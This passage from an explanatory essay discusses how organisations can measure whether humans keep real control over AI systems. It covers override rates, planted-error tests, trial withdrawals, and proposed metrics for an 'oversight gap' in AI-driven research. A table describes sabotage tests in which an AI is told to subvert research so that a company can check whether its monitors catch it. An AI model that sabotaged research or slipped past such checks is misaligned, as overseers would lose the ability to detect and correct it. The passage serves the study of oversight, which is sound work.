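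Suppose two offices each receive 100 recommendations and reject three.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations received | 3 | 10 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 0 | 3 |
| Bad recommendations approved | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

Office A's review is perfect, while Office B would do better to approve everything. Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If an office's rate falls from 10% to 3%, the AI may be making fewer mistakes while staff still catch them all. The rate would also fall to 3% if the AI made as many mistakes as before but staff now caught only three in ten.

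Each office could test for the difference by slipping 20 known errors into its queue, much as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. Office A should catch most of them and Office B hardly any. A slow decline is much harder to detect. If staff go from catching 60% of errors to catching 50%, an office needs nearly 400 planted errors before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A board that makes a few dozen decisions a year can't run such a test. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

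An official who takes 20 seconds to decide on a file that takes five minutes to read hasn't reviewed it. But a longer time doesn't show that she has, because even in an hour she may check the wrong things, as many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did. People's sense of control is also an uncertain guide, because it may not match what they do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines questionnaires with measures of behaviour to study drivers of partly automated cars.

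Scope is easier to measure, since somebody usually has to give an AI access before it can take on a new task. A long list of permissions shows only that an organisation has delegated a great deal. A list that keeps growing, and that nobody has ever considered as a whole, suggests drift. But the list leaves out indirect influence, such as the bed software's effect on the hospital's budget.

To find out who sets the options, an organisation could ask people, for a random sample of decisions, to write down their own options before they see the AI's. If people often prefer an option that the AI left out, the AI's list has been limiting them. If they can no longer think of any options themselves, they depend on the AI's list. Boudreaux told RAND that he similarly sets out his own ideas before asking a model, because he worries that he would otherwise tend to accept whatever it gave him.

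A trial withdrawal tests whether people can manage without the system. An office switches it off for a while, and independent reviewers grade a sample of the decisions staff make without it. The work will probably get worse because the system was presumably useful, so a drop in quality doesn't by itself show that people have lost control. The office should compare the results with the lowest standard it can accept and with earlier trials. If people do worse in each trial than in the one before, they are losing the ability to take decisions back from the system.

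A one-day trial could make staff look less capable than they would be after a month. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, people did worst just after losing the aid. Announcing the trial in advance may make staff look more capable, because they can practise or bring in extra help.

Planting errors in the system's advice tests whether staff are checking it, and withdrawing the system tests whether they could decide alone. If Office B's staff miss the planted errors but work well without the system, they are probably not paying enough attention, and may only need fewer cases to review. If they fail both tests, they have probably lost the skill. Staff who catch the errors but can't work unaided can still refuse bad advice, though they depend on the system for a better answer.

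### The oversight gap in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to companies that use AI to develop AI. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. It distinguishes both from capacity, the oversight a company could provide, because a company may leave some capacity unused to save money or through negligence.

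Suppose a laboratory's AI agents make 1,000 changes a week, and each needs a 15-minute review. The reviews take 250 of the reviewers' 300 available hours, so every change gets reviewed. If the agents triple their output, reviewing every change would take 750 hours, so at least 450 hours of review would not get done. The laboratory could close that gap by deciding that two-thirds of the changes are safe enough to leave unreviewed, provided it is right about which ones.

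AI could narrow or widen the gap. It can free researchers to spend more time on review, and AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept. But researchers who do less of the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. Faster progress could also make each decision more consequential, so each would need more careful review.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the extent of automation and its effects. Five of them bear most directly on human control.

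| What a company would track | What it would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with deliberate sabotage | How often its checks catch an AI that it has told to subvert the research | Doesn't show whether an AI would do this unprompted |
| High-stakes decisions | What part AI played in choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | How long they spend reviewing AI's work | Time doesn't show how well they reviewed it |
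| Defects | How many AI outputs turn out to be faulty, with and without human review | Includes only the faults that somebody finds |
| Permissions | Which actions AI may take without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

The survey of high-stakes decisions would help most in determining whether strategic decisions follow operational ones. It would record whether people chose from AI-generated options and whether they adopted AI recommendations without significant changes. Anthropic's session data can't show either, because they credit each decision to either the user or Claude.

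Chan and colleagues rate this survey as highly sensitive because the answers would reveal a company's strategy. They expect companies to be much more willing to share benchmark scores and staff estimates of productivity, which are weak evidence of who is in control. Companies that publish voluntarily will therefore tend to leave out the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of these figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

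They also advise reading the metrics together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while more of its work turns out to be defective, people should be seriously concerned. A fall in the number of defects found is harder to interpret, because the work may have improved or people may have become worse at finding faults. Tests with deliberate sabotage would help to show which, as planted errors do in an office.

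Chan and colleagues measure changes in the need for oversight. They don't try to say how much oversight is enough, since people disagree about how much delay or expense safety is worth. Measuring changes is enough to detect drift, but a company can't use it to determine whether the oversight gap was already too large when it began measuring.

### Results that would count against drift

If people kept control of goals while leaving more operational decisions to AI, that would be strong evidence against the claim that strategic decisions follow operational ones. Suppose that over five years an organisation doubles the share of operational decisions it leaves to AI. People still propose as large a share of the goals and options as before, and the AI's work still changes promptly whenever they change a goal. There would then be no sign that the organisation's strategy was moving to the AI.

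Other results would count against other steps in the argument. If staff kept catching the same share of planted errors as the AI became more reliable, that would undermine the claim that good advice makes people review it less carefully. If organisations repeatedly withdrew an AI successfully, or changed suppliers or took back permissions without a crisis, that would show their dependence had not become irreversible. Virginia's judges appeared to use their risk scores less over time, which is a modest example of people moving away from a machine's advice.

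A hospital could pass one of these tests and fail another. Its staff might write good bed schedules when the software is withdrawn, while its board still chooses from budgets the software drafted. Supporters and critics of the drift argument should therefore agree beforehand which decisions they are testing and how large a change would matter. Otherwise supporters can answer any good result by saying that control has not been lost yet.

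Critics can also fairly object if supporters count every transfer of authority as drift. A board that votes to let software assign beds, sets limits and reviews the results a year later has delegated a decision. Drift occurs if the software's influence then spreads beyond what the board approved, for example because its figures begin to determine the budget. To recognise drift, the hospital needs to know how it made decisions before it installed the software. It should test in advance how many bad schedules its manager catches and record who proposes the budget options, because it can't collect this information afterwards.
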